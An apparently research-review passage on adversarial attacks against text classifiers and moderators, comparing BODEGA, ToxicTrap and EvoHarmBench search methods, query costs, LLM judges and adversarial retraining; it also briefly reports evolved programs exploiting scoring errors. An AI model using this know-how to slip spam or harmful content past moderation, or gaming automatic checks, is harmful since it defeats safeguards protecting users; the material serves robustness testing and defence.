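The organisers of InCrediblAE, the 2024 competition on misinformation classifiers, ranked its six teams by BODEGA score and then checked some of the results by hand. They took 100 successful texts from each team, all from attacks on the hardened RoBERTa classifier in the fact-checking task. One organiser and one participant judged whether each text preserved the original meaning, changed it or made no sense, and another organiser helped to settle disagreements. The two judges' initial agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

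The last column multiplies each team's success rate by the share of its checked texts that kept their meaning.

| Team | Success rate | BLEURT | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, by human judgement | Success with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
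| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

The human ranking is almost the reverse of the BODEGA ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.94. This is partly because the BODEGA score rises with the success rate, while the judges saw only successful texts. BLEURT alone is closer to what the judges were asked to assess, but its rank correlation with their results is only 0.09. Neither correlation is precise, because there were only six teams. Still, BLEURT is not a safe guide to meaning, since it gave one team 0.84 and another 0.78 when the judges found 7% of the first team's texts faithful and 96% of the second's.

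*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* reports that, in a sample of the team's own edits, about half introduced false information, such as changing "athlete" to "maid", and about a quarter negated the original. Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. The paper explains that BLEURT's average hides such changes when the rest of the text is intact. In the fact-checking task, for example, BODEGA splits each text into a claim and its evidence. If the evidence is unchanged and the altered claim scores only 0.6, the average is 0.8.

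Fact-checking is an especially hard case because changing one name or date can change the whole claim, which is partly why the organisers chose it. The results may be less extreme for spam or insults. The judges rated whether a text kept its meaning, not whether it was true, so a false claim could change its meaning and still be false.

SINAI achieved its near-perfect result mainly by swapping characters for others that look alike, which leaves the words readable. But Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that unusual letter shapes could make readers suspicious, and the competition did not test this.

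### When clumsy wording still works

Strict constraints reduce false successes, but they can also hide real weaknesses in the classifier by rejecting unnatural texts that still serve their purpose. A spammer doesn't need perfect grammar, and a reader who wants a forbidden product may put up with very odd wording. In an example from Morris and colleagues, people who download an illegally shared PDF may know that someone has altered it and not care, as long as they can still read the content.

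Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural texts are often poor attacks, since a phishing email in awkward English may put its targets on guard. They also say that the right criteria depend on the threat. Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different readers. The standard should therefore follow from the question. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results for TextFooler show how much the answer can vary:

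| Question | What the altered text must do | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier mislabel this text? | Still belong to the original class | Readers gave the original label to 85.9% |
| Can a writer get this message through? | Keep the original meaning | Average rating of 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning |
| Would the message also look normal to a reader? | Keep the meaning and read naturally | Readers suspected 61.5% of being computer-altered |

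If an edited advert for pills ends up selling something else, it still counts as a success for the first question, because the filter should still block it as an unwanted advert. It is a failure for the second, because it no longer carries the spammer's message. A developer repairing a classifier may care most about the first question, while a platform that wants to know what a determined spammer could achieve needs to answer the second. The third matters most when the writer has to deceive the reader as well as the classifier.

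None of these questions requires the altered text to be as close to the original as possible. If readers understand the message and the classifier accepts the text, a limit on edit distance or perplexity can only exclude successes.

### Language models as judges

A tester can ask a language-model judge a specific question, such as whether a rewritten advert still offers the same product. But the judge's answers can depend heavily on how the tester asks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that judges are vulnerable to manipulation, and that their robustness varies greatly with the prompt template and the choice of model.

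*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measured both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances by two judges. In one test, the judges assessed restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the opinion of the food or service. They rejected half of the edits that were correct according to human labels, partly because of poor fluency or other changes that the labels did not cover. In tests with planted faults, both judges accepted garbled texts and changed occupations at most 10% of the time, but they accepted small changes of fact 52% to 88% of the time. The acceptance rule allowed minor changes in meaning, so not all of these acceptances were mistakes, but the rule would be too lenient for fact-checking texts.

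Some judges assess whether a text is harmful instead of comparing it with an original, which is necessary when a language model writes the text from scratch. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels on the outputs of attacked language models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they substantially overstated how often attacks succeeded. One cause was that developers had validated them on outputs from different models. The intent ratings in EvoHarmBench also differed little between harmful and harmless rewrites.

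If a tester knows both error rates, it is possible to correct the overall figure. Let t be the share of faithful texts that the judge accepts, f the share of unfaithful texts that it accepts, and a the share of all texts that it accepts. The true share of faithful texts is then

(a − f) / (t − f).

If a judge accepts 50% of faithful texts, 10% of unfaithful ones, and 30% overall, the true share of faithful texts is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 50%. Without the correction, the tester would report 30%. The formula gives unstable results when the acceptance rates for faithful and unfaithful texts are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes between the two.

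The judges' error rates have to come from texts that the search produced. People wrote the restaurant edits without trying to fool the judges, but a search that uses a judge to check meaning will tend to find texts that the judge gets wrong. A tester can avoid this problem by using one judge during the search and having people rate a random sample of the results. With a sample of 100 texts, the standard error of the share that kept their meaning is at most 5 percentage points.

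The people rating the sample can compare each text with a summary of the original instead of comparing the two versions word by word. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people rated how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. Rewrites by people scored lower than the originals, but rewrites by a language model did not, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites. This method allows changes of wording that keep the main message, but raters can miss a changed detail if the summary leaves it out.

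## Success rates and costs compared

A fair comparison of two search methods uses the same texts, target classifier, search space and query budget for both. In their 2020 benchmark, Yoo and colleagues held the first three fixed, then repeated the comparison with limits on the number of queries.

Their results show why search methods have to be compared on the same search space. A greedy search that ranked words by the unknown token succeeded against BERT on business reviews 33.2% of the time with near-synonyms from a word embedding, 55.3% with a thesaurus and 92.3% with HowNet, the dictionary of units of meaning. Changing the source of substitutes moved this method's success rate by 59 percentage points, while the best and worst search methods were only 17 to 24 points apart with any one source.

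### The 2020 benchmark

These are the results for BERT on business reviews, with substitutes from the thesaurus:

| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy (unknown token) | 55.3% | 232 | 9.0% |
| Ranked greedy (PWWS) | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
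| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

The genetic algorithm is a poor choice here, since full greedy search succeeded slightly more often with less than a fifth of the queries. Among the other methods, each percentage point gained in success rate took about 160 extra queries when moving from ranked to full greedy search, about 2,000 from full greedy to beam search, and about 2,500 from beam search to the swarm.

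Across all 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and source of substitutes, the swarm beat a beam of eight by an average of only 1.2 points. It used 6.3 times as many queries on average, or 10.8 times with one extreme case included. Its advantage averaged 2.8 points on the long business reviews, but only 0.1 on the much shorter film reviews and sentence pairs. A beam of eight covers a much smaller part of the search space in a long text, which may explain the larger gap there.

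The share of words changed is measured only on texts for which every method fooled the classifier, which are presumably the easier ones. On these, beam search changed half as many words as ranked greedy search. It also kept the text more natural, raising perplexity by 46% instead of 92%. Extra queries can therefore be worthwhile even when they add few successes, because fewer edits leave fewer places where the meaning could have changed.

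### Failed searches and query limits

The query averages in this benchmark leave out failed searches, which can use the most queries. Suppose a search succeeds on 50 of 100 texts with 200 queries each, and uses 1,000 queries on each of the other 50. The published average would be 200, but the tester would have used 60,000 queries to get 50 adversarial examples, or 1,200 per example.

Averaging queries over successes only can also make a stronger search look slower than it is. Suppose a second search solves the same 50 texts with 200 queries each, and ten harder ones with 2,000 each. Its average rises to 500 queries, although it was just as fast on the 50 texts that both searches solved.

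A query limit avoids both problems, because the tester counts how many texts each search solves within the limit. Yoo and colleagues did this for limits of up to 20,000 queries per business review and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, ranked greedy searches did relatively well within a few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the number of queries grew. The genetic algorithm and the swarm did worse. On sentence pairs, ranking the words first didn't help, because a search can test most of the available edits directly with about the same number of queries.

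Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything longer than a few sentences. For the highest success rate on long texts, regardless of the number of queries, they suggest beam search or particle swarm optimization. The advice on short texts is reasonable, since with thesaurus substitutes on sentence pairs, beam search with a width of eight succeeded 52.6% of the time with 49 queries, compared with 47.3% and 30 queries for ranked greedy search.

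### ToxicTrap

The 2020 benchmark used sentiment and sentence-pair classifiers, which aren't used to moderate content. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on toxicity classifiers. Its set of attacks, ToxicTrap, starts only from toxic texts that the classifier flags, and an attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the edited text benign.

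This goal matters when a classifier has more than two classes. One target classifier sorts tweets into benign, offensive and hateful. In an ordinary untargeted attack, a change from hateful to offensive would count as a success, even though a platform might block the tweet either way.

Another target can give one comment several labels at once, such as insult, threat and obscene. Here the benign label has to score above 0.5 and all five toxic labels below 0.5. To guide the search, ToxicTrap adds up the benign score and, for each toxic label, 1 minus its score:

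guide = benign + Σ (1 − toxic label).

This sum can rank a failed text above a successful one. A text with scores of 0.90 for benign, 0.60 for insult and 0.02 for the other four labels gets 5.22, but it fails because the classifier still flags it as an insult. A text with 0.55 for benign and 0.45 for every toxic label passes but gets only 3.30. According to the published pseudocode, the program checks for success only when the sum exceeds the highest so far, so it could query the second text after the first and not detect the success. This is probably rare, since the labels tend to rise and fall together and the attack succeeded on over 98% of comments.

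Bespalov and colleagues allowed near-synonyms and character changes, such as misspellings and lookalike letters. They required matching parts of speech and a minimum sentence similarity. They also state that they capped changes at 10% of words, but the searches changed about 19% or more of the words in tweets on average, so the cap may have worked differently on short texts.

| Search | Comments, toxic or not | Comments, several labels | Tweets, three classes |
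|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy (unknown token) | 99.27% (48) | 98.75% (49) | 72.23% (48) |
| Ranked greedy (weighted saliency) | 99.19% (407) | 98.51% (420) | 74.71% (179) |
| Genetic algorithm | 92.67% (846) | 88.91% (877) | 80.49% (1,026) |
| Beam search | 99.68% (659) | 99.54% (756) | 90.07% (442) |

The numbers in brackets are average query counts. The comments come from Wikipedia discussion pages. The comment classifiers use DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the tweet classifier uses BERT itself.

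### Where extra search paid

Beam search gained 18 points over ranked greedy search on the tweets but less than half a point on the simpler comment task, mainly because ranked greedy search failed on only 0.73% of those comments. Beam search removed a similar share of ranked greedy search's failures on all three tasks: 56% on the simpler comment task, 63% on the comments with several labels, and 64% on the tweets.

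If the query averages cover every attempt, beam search needed about 149,000 extra queries for each additional success on the simpler comment task, compared with about 2,200 on the tweets. A tester who doesn't know how hard a target is can run ranked greedy search on every text first, then use beam search only on the texts where greedy search failed.

The tweets may have been harder to attack partly because of the training data. About 83% of the training tweets were offensive or hateful, compared with about 5% of the training comments. A classifier trained mostly on toxic texts may still label a text toxic after an edit removes the strongest evidence, whereas one trained mostly on harmless texts may default to "benign". Bespalov and colleagues don't test this, and the texts in the two datasets also differ in length and style.

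The genetic algorithm did worse than ranked greedy search on comments but better on tweets. It picks the words to change largely at random, which wastes many attempts in a long comment where only one or two words matter. In a short tweet, it soon tries changing every word and can then find combinations that greedy search misses.

Giving the search more substitutes can raise its success rate with fewer extra queries than searching more widely. In a separate test on tweets, without character changes, Bespalov and colleagues varied how many near-synonyms the ranked greedy search could try for each word. Going from 5 to 20 raised its success rate from 33.7% to 66.7% and took only 19 more queries. Going from 20 to 50 added 3.3 points and doubled the queries. But more distant neighbours in an embedding are more likely to mean something else, so some of the added successes may be false. Bespalov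 and colleagues discuss examples in which substitutes predicted by a language model removed the toxic meaning altogether.

### The case that simple heuristics are enough

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, argue that benchmarks like Yoo and colleagues' are so easy that they don't distinguish good searches from bad ones. They first tried to improve on existing methods by estimating a gradient. Their program queried the classifier with several neighbours of a word, used the changes in the classifier's output to estimate a promising direction in the embedding space, and moved to the nearest real word. This gave little or no improvement, so they tried much simpler rules.

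The simplest rule goes through the words in random order, tries one random near-synonym for each, and keeps it only if the classifier's output moves toward a misclassification. One variant always tries the closest permitted substitute, and another always tries the farthest. A fourth rule goes through the text repeatedly until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews, first with the strict meaning constraints of the 2020 benchmark and then without any.

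| Search | Strict: success | Strict: queries | No constraints: success | No constraints: queries | No constraints: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest neighbour | 11.1% | 5 | 55.5% | 13 | 30% |
| Random neighbour | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 51% |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27% |
| Random, repeated | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 38% |
| Ranked greedy (unknown token) | 17.8% | 30 | 99.6% | 154 | 17% |
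| Full greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 | 9% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 | 11% |

Under the strict constraints, repeatedly trying random words did almost as well as ranked greedy search, with half the queries. Berger and colleagues attribute this to how few substitutes the constraints allow. The embedding contains 65,713 words, which have an average of 0.72 neighbours each at the required similarity. Most words have none, and the rest average 2.63.

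On those averages, a 20-word review has five or six editable words with two or three substitutes each, which gives a search space of roughly 1,200 variants. Querying them all would take half as many queries as the swarm uses on average. The other constraints would rule out some of these variants too. In a space this small, nearly any method will find a successful variant if one exists.

The results without constraints are weaker evidence against search than they appear. Random substitution reached a 98.7% success rate with 16 queries, but it changed 38% of the words with no check on their meaning. Full greedy search used more queries but changed only 9% of the words, a benefit that success rates alone don't show. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated rule also had an unfair advantage because, unlike the other searches, it could edit the same word more than once.

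Their objection fits some of the other results. ToxicTrap's comment classifiers were so easy to fool that the choice of search hardly mattered, except that the genetic algorithm did worse. The objection doesn't fit the results on tweets, where beam search beat ranked greedy search by 18 points, or those on film reviews with HowNet substitutes in the 2020 benchmark. On those reviews, the search that edited words in random order but still chose the best substitute for each succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for full greedy search and 82.4% for the swarm. Berger and colleagues tested only BERT on film reviews and sentence pairs, with substitutes from one embedding. A benchmark can show differences between search methods if it offers enough substitutes for the choice to matter and the target resists the simplest attacks.

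Published query counts can be uncertain. Their paper gives an average of 2,659 queries for the genetic algorithm on film reviews under the strict constraints, whereas Yoo and colleagues give 516 for nominally the same setting. The cause of the difference is unclear.

### BODEGA's comparison of whole attacks

BODEGA, the benchmark for misinformation classifiers, compares complete attacks, each with its own substitutes and constraints. A developer can use its results to choose a ready-made attack, but not to determine how much of an attack's success comes from its search. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers, with about 400 texts for each of four tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over the classifiers, with average queries in brackets. Unlike the 2020 benchmark, BODEGA averages queries over all texts, including those where the attack failed.

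| Attack | News articles | Propaganda passages | Factual claims | Rumour threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 90% (910) | 72% (76) | 83% (153) | 62% (860) |
| Genetic algorithm | 81% (1,741) | 84% (887) | 77% (846) | 53% (2,605) |
| PWWS | 79% (2,052) | 74% (132) | 69% (226) | 46% (1,107) |
| TextFooler | 77% (793) | 72% (62) | 70% (110) | 46% (654) |
| Particle swarm | 40% (309) | 68% (100) | 65% (145) | 26% (330) |
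| BAE | 60% (589) | 21% (33) | 53% (79) | 24% (311) |
| DeepWordBug | 33% (391) | 26% (27) | 31% (54) | 19% (236) |
| SCPN | 82% (12) | 54% (12) | 66% (12) | 41% (11) |

SCPN, which paraphrases the whole text without using the classifier's scores, had an 82% success rate on news articles with only 12 queries. However, its paraphrased articles averaged 0.09 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, so the classifier was mostly judging a different text. BERT-ATTACK had the best combined score for success and similarity on three of the four tasks. The genetic algorithm had the best score on propaganda passages, which are single sentences, but used more than ten times as many queries there as BERT-ATTACK.

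Attacks that use the same or similar algorithms can differ widely in query count and success rate. Particle swarm optimization averaged 309 queries on news articles in BODEGA and 28,971 on much shorter business reviews in the 2020 benchmark, presumably because the two software packages implement it differently or run it with different settings. BAE and BERT-ATTACK both take their substitutes from BERT, but BAE succeeded on 21% of propaganda passages and BERT-ATTACK on 72%.

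Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring texts for each task from BERT-ATTACK's runs against the weakest classifier. Of these 80 texts, 14 had changed so much in meaning that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of the 14 were rumour threads and one was a news article. A news article repeats its message throughout, so altering one sentence seldom changes the overall meaning, whereas replies in a rumour thread are often off topic. The share of texts whose meaning changed this much was probably higher among all the successful attacks, since these 80 were the best-scoring.

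### The direction of the error

The success rates in that table count errors in both directions, including credible texts that an edit made the classifier reject. A moderator testing for evasion needs only the cases where non-credible text passes. BODEGA tests those cases separately, and the results differ a good deal. Its BODEGA score combines success with similarity to the original text. Against BERT on rumour threads, the best attack scored 0.20 with 4,425 queries when errors in either direction counted, and 0.39 with 174 queries when only evasion counted.

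Evasion was the easier goal for propaganda and rumours in seven of eight comparisons, with one tie. For news articles and factual claims, it was the harder goal in seven of eight. This pattern matches the balance of the data, as only about 30% of the propaganda and rumour texts are non-credible, compared with about half in the other two tasks. A classifier trained on more credible texts may default to "credible" when the evidence is weak, which would make evasion easier. The same tendency would help explain why comments were easy to attack and tweets were hard in ToxicTrap. A success rate measured on a balanced test set could therefore be a poor guide to a classifier trained on mostly harmless messages.

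### Larger models as targets

Przybyła and colleagues found that newer and larger classifiers were often easier to fool. These are the highest BODEGA scores that any attack reached when only evasion counted:

| Target classifier | News articles | Propaganda passages | Factual claims | Rumour threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (1 million parameters) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
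| Gemma (2 billion) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The smallest classifier was the most vulnerable on every task, so the finding applies only to the three that started from pretrained language models. Among those, BERT was the most robust on three tasks. On factual claims, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.52, 27% higher than the 0.41 against BERT, although that model classified unaltered claims more accurately. On news articles, however, the largest model was by far the most robust.

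Some of these differences are small given how few texts were tested. The evasion test uses only non-credible texts that the classifier got right, which leaves roughly 200 factual claims and perhaps 100 rumour threads. The gap on factual claims is probably real, but the gap of 0.05 on rumours could easily be due to chance.

The models also differed in training as well as size. The researchers fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters, but to save computing power they trained the Gemma models by adjusting a small number of added parameters and storing the rest at reduced precision. The experiment can't separate the effects of size and training method, but it does show that higher accuracy on ordinary texts doesn't guarantee robustness.

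### Learning from one attack to the next

Every search in these tables starts afresh with each text. XARELLO, a later attack that uses BODEGA's data, carries over what it has learned from earlier texts. Przybyła and colleagues describe an adaptation phase in which the attacker first attacks many texts on the same classifier. It learns which changes tend to work through reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices according to the rewards they bring. It can then attack new texts with far fewer queries.

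Adaptation saves queries overall only if the attacker has enough later texts. If, for example, it takes 100,000 queries and reduces the number needed for each later attack from 150 to 20, the attacker breaks even after about 770 texts. A developer who tests thousands of messages on their own classifier could save many queries, while someone with one message to send would use far more than without adaptation. A comparison that reports only the 20 queries per attack omits the 100,000 used for adaptation.

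XARELLO also needs the classifier's scores, and Przybyła and colleagues note that it may not work if the classifier changes often, since each update can make what it has learned out of date. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which attacks misinformation detectors with text rewritten by a language model, rejects reinforcement learning, arguing that such methods need frequent, detailed feedback that is too expensive to collect when a commercial service limits queries and charges for each one. It instead uses a second language model to revise the rewriting instructions based on the record of earlier attempts.

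### Equal budgets and newer targets

The TREPAT experiment gave every attack the same query limit, but like BODEGA it compared whole attacks, each with its own source of rewordings.

All the targets in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. EvoHarmBench tested moderators from 2026, but with only one search method, so its results rank the moderators and cannot be used to compare search methods. The methods could well rank differently on newer targets. For example, if a guard model's scores bunch near 0 and 1, a greedy or beam search has less information for choosing between candidates, while searches that need only a verdict would be less affected.

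A proper test would give each search method the same language-model rewordings of the same texts and the same number of queries to a current moderation classifier. It would also include a control that picks rewordings at random, since Berger and colleagues' results show how well random selection can do.

### The full cost of a search

Queries are only one of the expenses. If a search uses a language model to propose rewordings, the tokens that the model reads and writes also cost money, as do calls to a language-model judge if one is used to check meaning. The search also takes time to run.

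The time an attack takes depends on the target. The table estimates it from the average number of queries needed against BERT on business reviews, using two rates from earlier studies. One reasoning moderator took ten seconds per verdict, and the TREPAT experiment allowed 50 attempts, which we treat as a daily limit.

| Search | Average queries | At ten seconds each | At 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
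| Ranked greedy | 232 | 39 minutes | 5 days |
| Full greedy | 1,480 | 4 hours | 30 days |
| Beam search, width 8 | 9,674 | 27 hours | 6 months |
| Particle swarm | 28,971 | 80 hours | 19 months |

These times assume that queries are sent one after another. A developer can often send many at once, in which case the number of rounds matters more than the number of queries. Full greedy search can test all its candidates for one edit in a single batch, so five edits take five rounds. Ranked greedy search needs one round for the ranking and another for each word it tries, including words where no substitute helps. With enough computing power, ranked greedy search could be slower despite using far fewer queries.

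The number of queries needed to get a useful adversarial example also depends on how many successful attacks preserve the text's meaning. BeamAttack averaged 499 queries on factual claims against the hardened RoBERTa classifier and succeeded every time. In the competition's human check of the same team's texts on that task, only 7% had kept their meaning. If both figures describe similar runs, each adversarial example that kept its meaning took about 7,100 queries. An attack with half the success rate and a better meaning check could easily need fewer.

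### Counting tokens

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of unit can matter in another field. They studied searches in which a language model writes computer programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model edits the best ones. Studies of such searches usually count the candidate programs, or proposals. As a control, these studies often have the model write the same number of programs without seeing earlier attempts.

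The researchers replayed 600 logged runs covering five tasks and three evolutionary methods. Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while each independently sampled program used 4,000 to 6,000. The evolutionary prompt is longer because it includes the program to be edited and some earlier ones. With equal numbers of proposals, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. With equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it won by 23% to 28%.

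Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of the accounting, but their table suggests a smaller effect. After they removed programs that exploited scoring errors, evolution's average lead over independent sampling was 9% with equal proposals and 7% with equal tokens. Equal tokens gave independent sampling more attempts, but these changed little because it had almost stopped improving. Evolution was still improving at the largest budget they compared, so they regard its measured lead as a lower bound.

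Excluding programs that exploited the scoring made a bigger difference. On a task of scheduling 300 transactions, the best evolved program appeared to do five times as well as the control, but it had scheduled only three. With such programs excluded, the best remaining evolved program led the control by 2%. A search for texts that evade a classifier can exploit an automatic meaning check in the same way.

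EvoHarmBench's method resembles these evolutionary searches, since its language model uses earlier verdicts to generate a new strategy. A control given the same number of tokens might produce many more independent rewrites than the twelve that match the method's number of rounds. But each rewrite also needs a verdict from the moderator, which a token budget doesn't count. For example, if an evolved rewrite used 25,000 tokens and an independent one used 5,000, a budget of 300,000 tokens would allow 12 evolved rewrites or 60 independent ones. A developer who runs the moderator locally may prefer the 60 independent rewrites, but an outsider limited to 50 queries could not submit them all.

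## Using the found inputs to test and retrain classifiers

A developer who finds an adversarial example before a spammer does can add it to the classifier's training data. *Adversarial training* means training a classifier on such examples with their correct labels. One round goes like this:

1. **Search.** The program looks for rewordings that fool the current classifier, starting from texts in the training set. It leaves the test texts alone.
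2. **Check the meaning.** People, or an automatic check with known error rates, separate the rewordings that are still unwanted from those that have become harmless.
3. **Label.** A rewording that is still spam gets the label "spam". One that has become harmless can go in too, as "not spam".
4. **Add.** The developer mixes the rewordings with the original training texts, because a classifier trained on rewordings alone could get worse at ordinary messages.
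5. **Retrain.** The classifier trains on the mixture.
6. **Search again.** The program attacks the retrained classifier from scratch, on texts that played no part in the training.

Copying the original labels without checking whether the meaning has changed can make the classifier worse. If a search turns "buy these pills" into "avoid these pills" and the developer labels the result as spam, the filter learns to block health warnings.

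### Why replaying old inputs overstates the gain

Submitting the old adversarial examples to the new classifier, called *replay*, takes fewer resources than the second search, but its results nearly always look good. The search kept only texts that the old classifier missed, so the new classifier cannot do worse on them. Even a classifier retrained on the same data from a different random start would probably catch some of them.

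Suppose an advert has 20 rewordings that pass the filter, and the search returns the first one it finds. After retraining on that one, the filter catches it and 14 others. Replaying the found input shows complete success, but a new search could still find the five rewordings that pass.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier against both replayed and fresh attacks in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They trained it to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then looked for injurious continuations that the classifier accepted, and the researchers retrained it on the results. They added 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 rewrites that contractors made with a search tool.

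The tool highlights the words with the largest gradients. When a contractor clicks on a word, it lists substitutes from a language model, ranked by how much they lower the classifier's score. This is close to greedy search, except that a person picks the edits and can reject any that remove the injury. Other contractors then label the result.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fool the original classifier | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
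| Time to fool the final classifier | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

The final classifier caught most of the rewrites aimed at earlier versions, but contractors with the tool could still fool it about every 26 minutes. Testing it only on the old rewrites would therefore have overstated its robustness. The contractors' new rewrites worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses already existed in those versions but nobody had found them.

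These times also depend on who is searching. The researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did with the same tool, partly because they looked for different things.

The improvement did not show up on an ordinary test set, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations at a strict threshold of about 0.002. At that threshold, the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. A story generator can produce another continuation when one is rejected, but a mail filter that rejected that share of harmless messages would be useless.

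### Retraining ToxicTrap's classifiers

Bespalov and colleagues retrained the classifier that sorts tweets into benign, offensive and hateful. They trained one version on examples from the ranked greedy attack and another on examples from five other attacks, including adapted forms of TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug. They then ran the ranked greedy attack again on each retrained classifier.

| Training data | Attack success | Average queries | Words changed | Macro F1 |
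|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 72.23% | 48 | 19% | 0.730 |
| Plus examples from one attack | 11.17% | 75 | 33% | 0.738 |
| Plus examples from five other attacks | 6.08% | 78 | 33% | 0.685 |

F1 combines how often a label is correct when the classifier assigns it with how often the classifier assigns the label to tweets that should have it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the three classes, weighting each equally.

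This is a large gain, and it was measured by running new searches rather than reusing the earlier attacks. The attacks that still succeeded also changed more of the words, so more of them probably lost the original meaning.

The fall in F1 after training on five attacks is harder to interpret. Recall, the share of a class that the classifier labels correctly, fell from an average of 0.710 to 0.641, but the published averages don't show which classes account for this. If the whole fall was in hateful tweets, the classifier mislabelled about 30 more of the 145 in the test set, perhaps as merely offensive. If it was in harmless tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged about another fifth of them, which would be a serious problem for a platform. Since every adversarial example in the training data was toxic, the classifier could have learned to treat odd spelling or unusual synonyms as signs of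 toxicity. Adding harmless tweets with the same kinds of edits to the training data would guard against this.

Bespalov and colleagues trained a classifier on five attacks and tested it on a sixth, which they call "unseen." All five training attacks use ranked greedy search, and between them they use the same kinds of near-synonyms and character changes as the test attack. The result therefore shows protection against a new combination of techniques that the classifier had already met in training.

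The retrained classifiers were also tested only with ranked greedy search. Before retraining, beam search succeeded on 90.07% of the tweets, with 64% fewer failures than greedy search. If it also had 64% fewer failures against the classifier trained on five attacks, it would succeed on about 66% of the tweets, compared with 6% for greedy search. The reduction may well be smaller on a retrained classifier, but the table doesn't rule out a success rate that high.

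The gains were smaller on Wikipedia comments, where the researchers trained on one attack. The attack success rate fell from 99.27% to 60.28% on the classifier with a single toxic label, and from 98.75% to 71.7% on the one with several labels. Macro F1 hardly changed for either classifier.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports a larger drop in ordinary accuracy from adversarial training, using one adversarial text for every three ordinary ones. On Jigsaw's comment data, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by 6.1 percentage points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Switching off two of the network's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, gave at least as much protection on the same data and lowered ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. On ToxiGen, however, adversarial training worked best, raising accuracy on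 adversarial texts by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa, and switching off heads worked worst.

### Training on ordinary moderation data

In EvoHarmBench, Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models for moderation and ran the full twelve-round search against each model before and after fine-tuning.

| Moderator | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
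| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

The one improvement came mainly from pornographic texts, on which the success rate of attacks against Qwen3-4B fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. Attacks on spam and on adverts that divert customers became slightly more successful.

However, the fine-tuning data were 5,000 ordinary posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, rather than inputs found by a search. The experiment therefore doesn't test adversarial training or contradict ToxicTrap's results. It suggests that fine-tuning on more ordinary posts does little to stop someone who keeps rewriting a rejected message.

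The attacks also differ. EvoHarmBench's language model can produce coded or figurative wording, a much wider range of changes than swapping synonyms and characters, so adversarial training might work less well against its rewrites. Jian and colleagues could test this by training a moderator on checked rewrites from some clusters, then running the search from scratch on the others.

### More computing power on both sides

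In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when attackers and developers both use more compute. They fine-tuned language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters as classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data.

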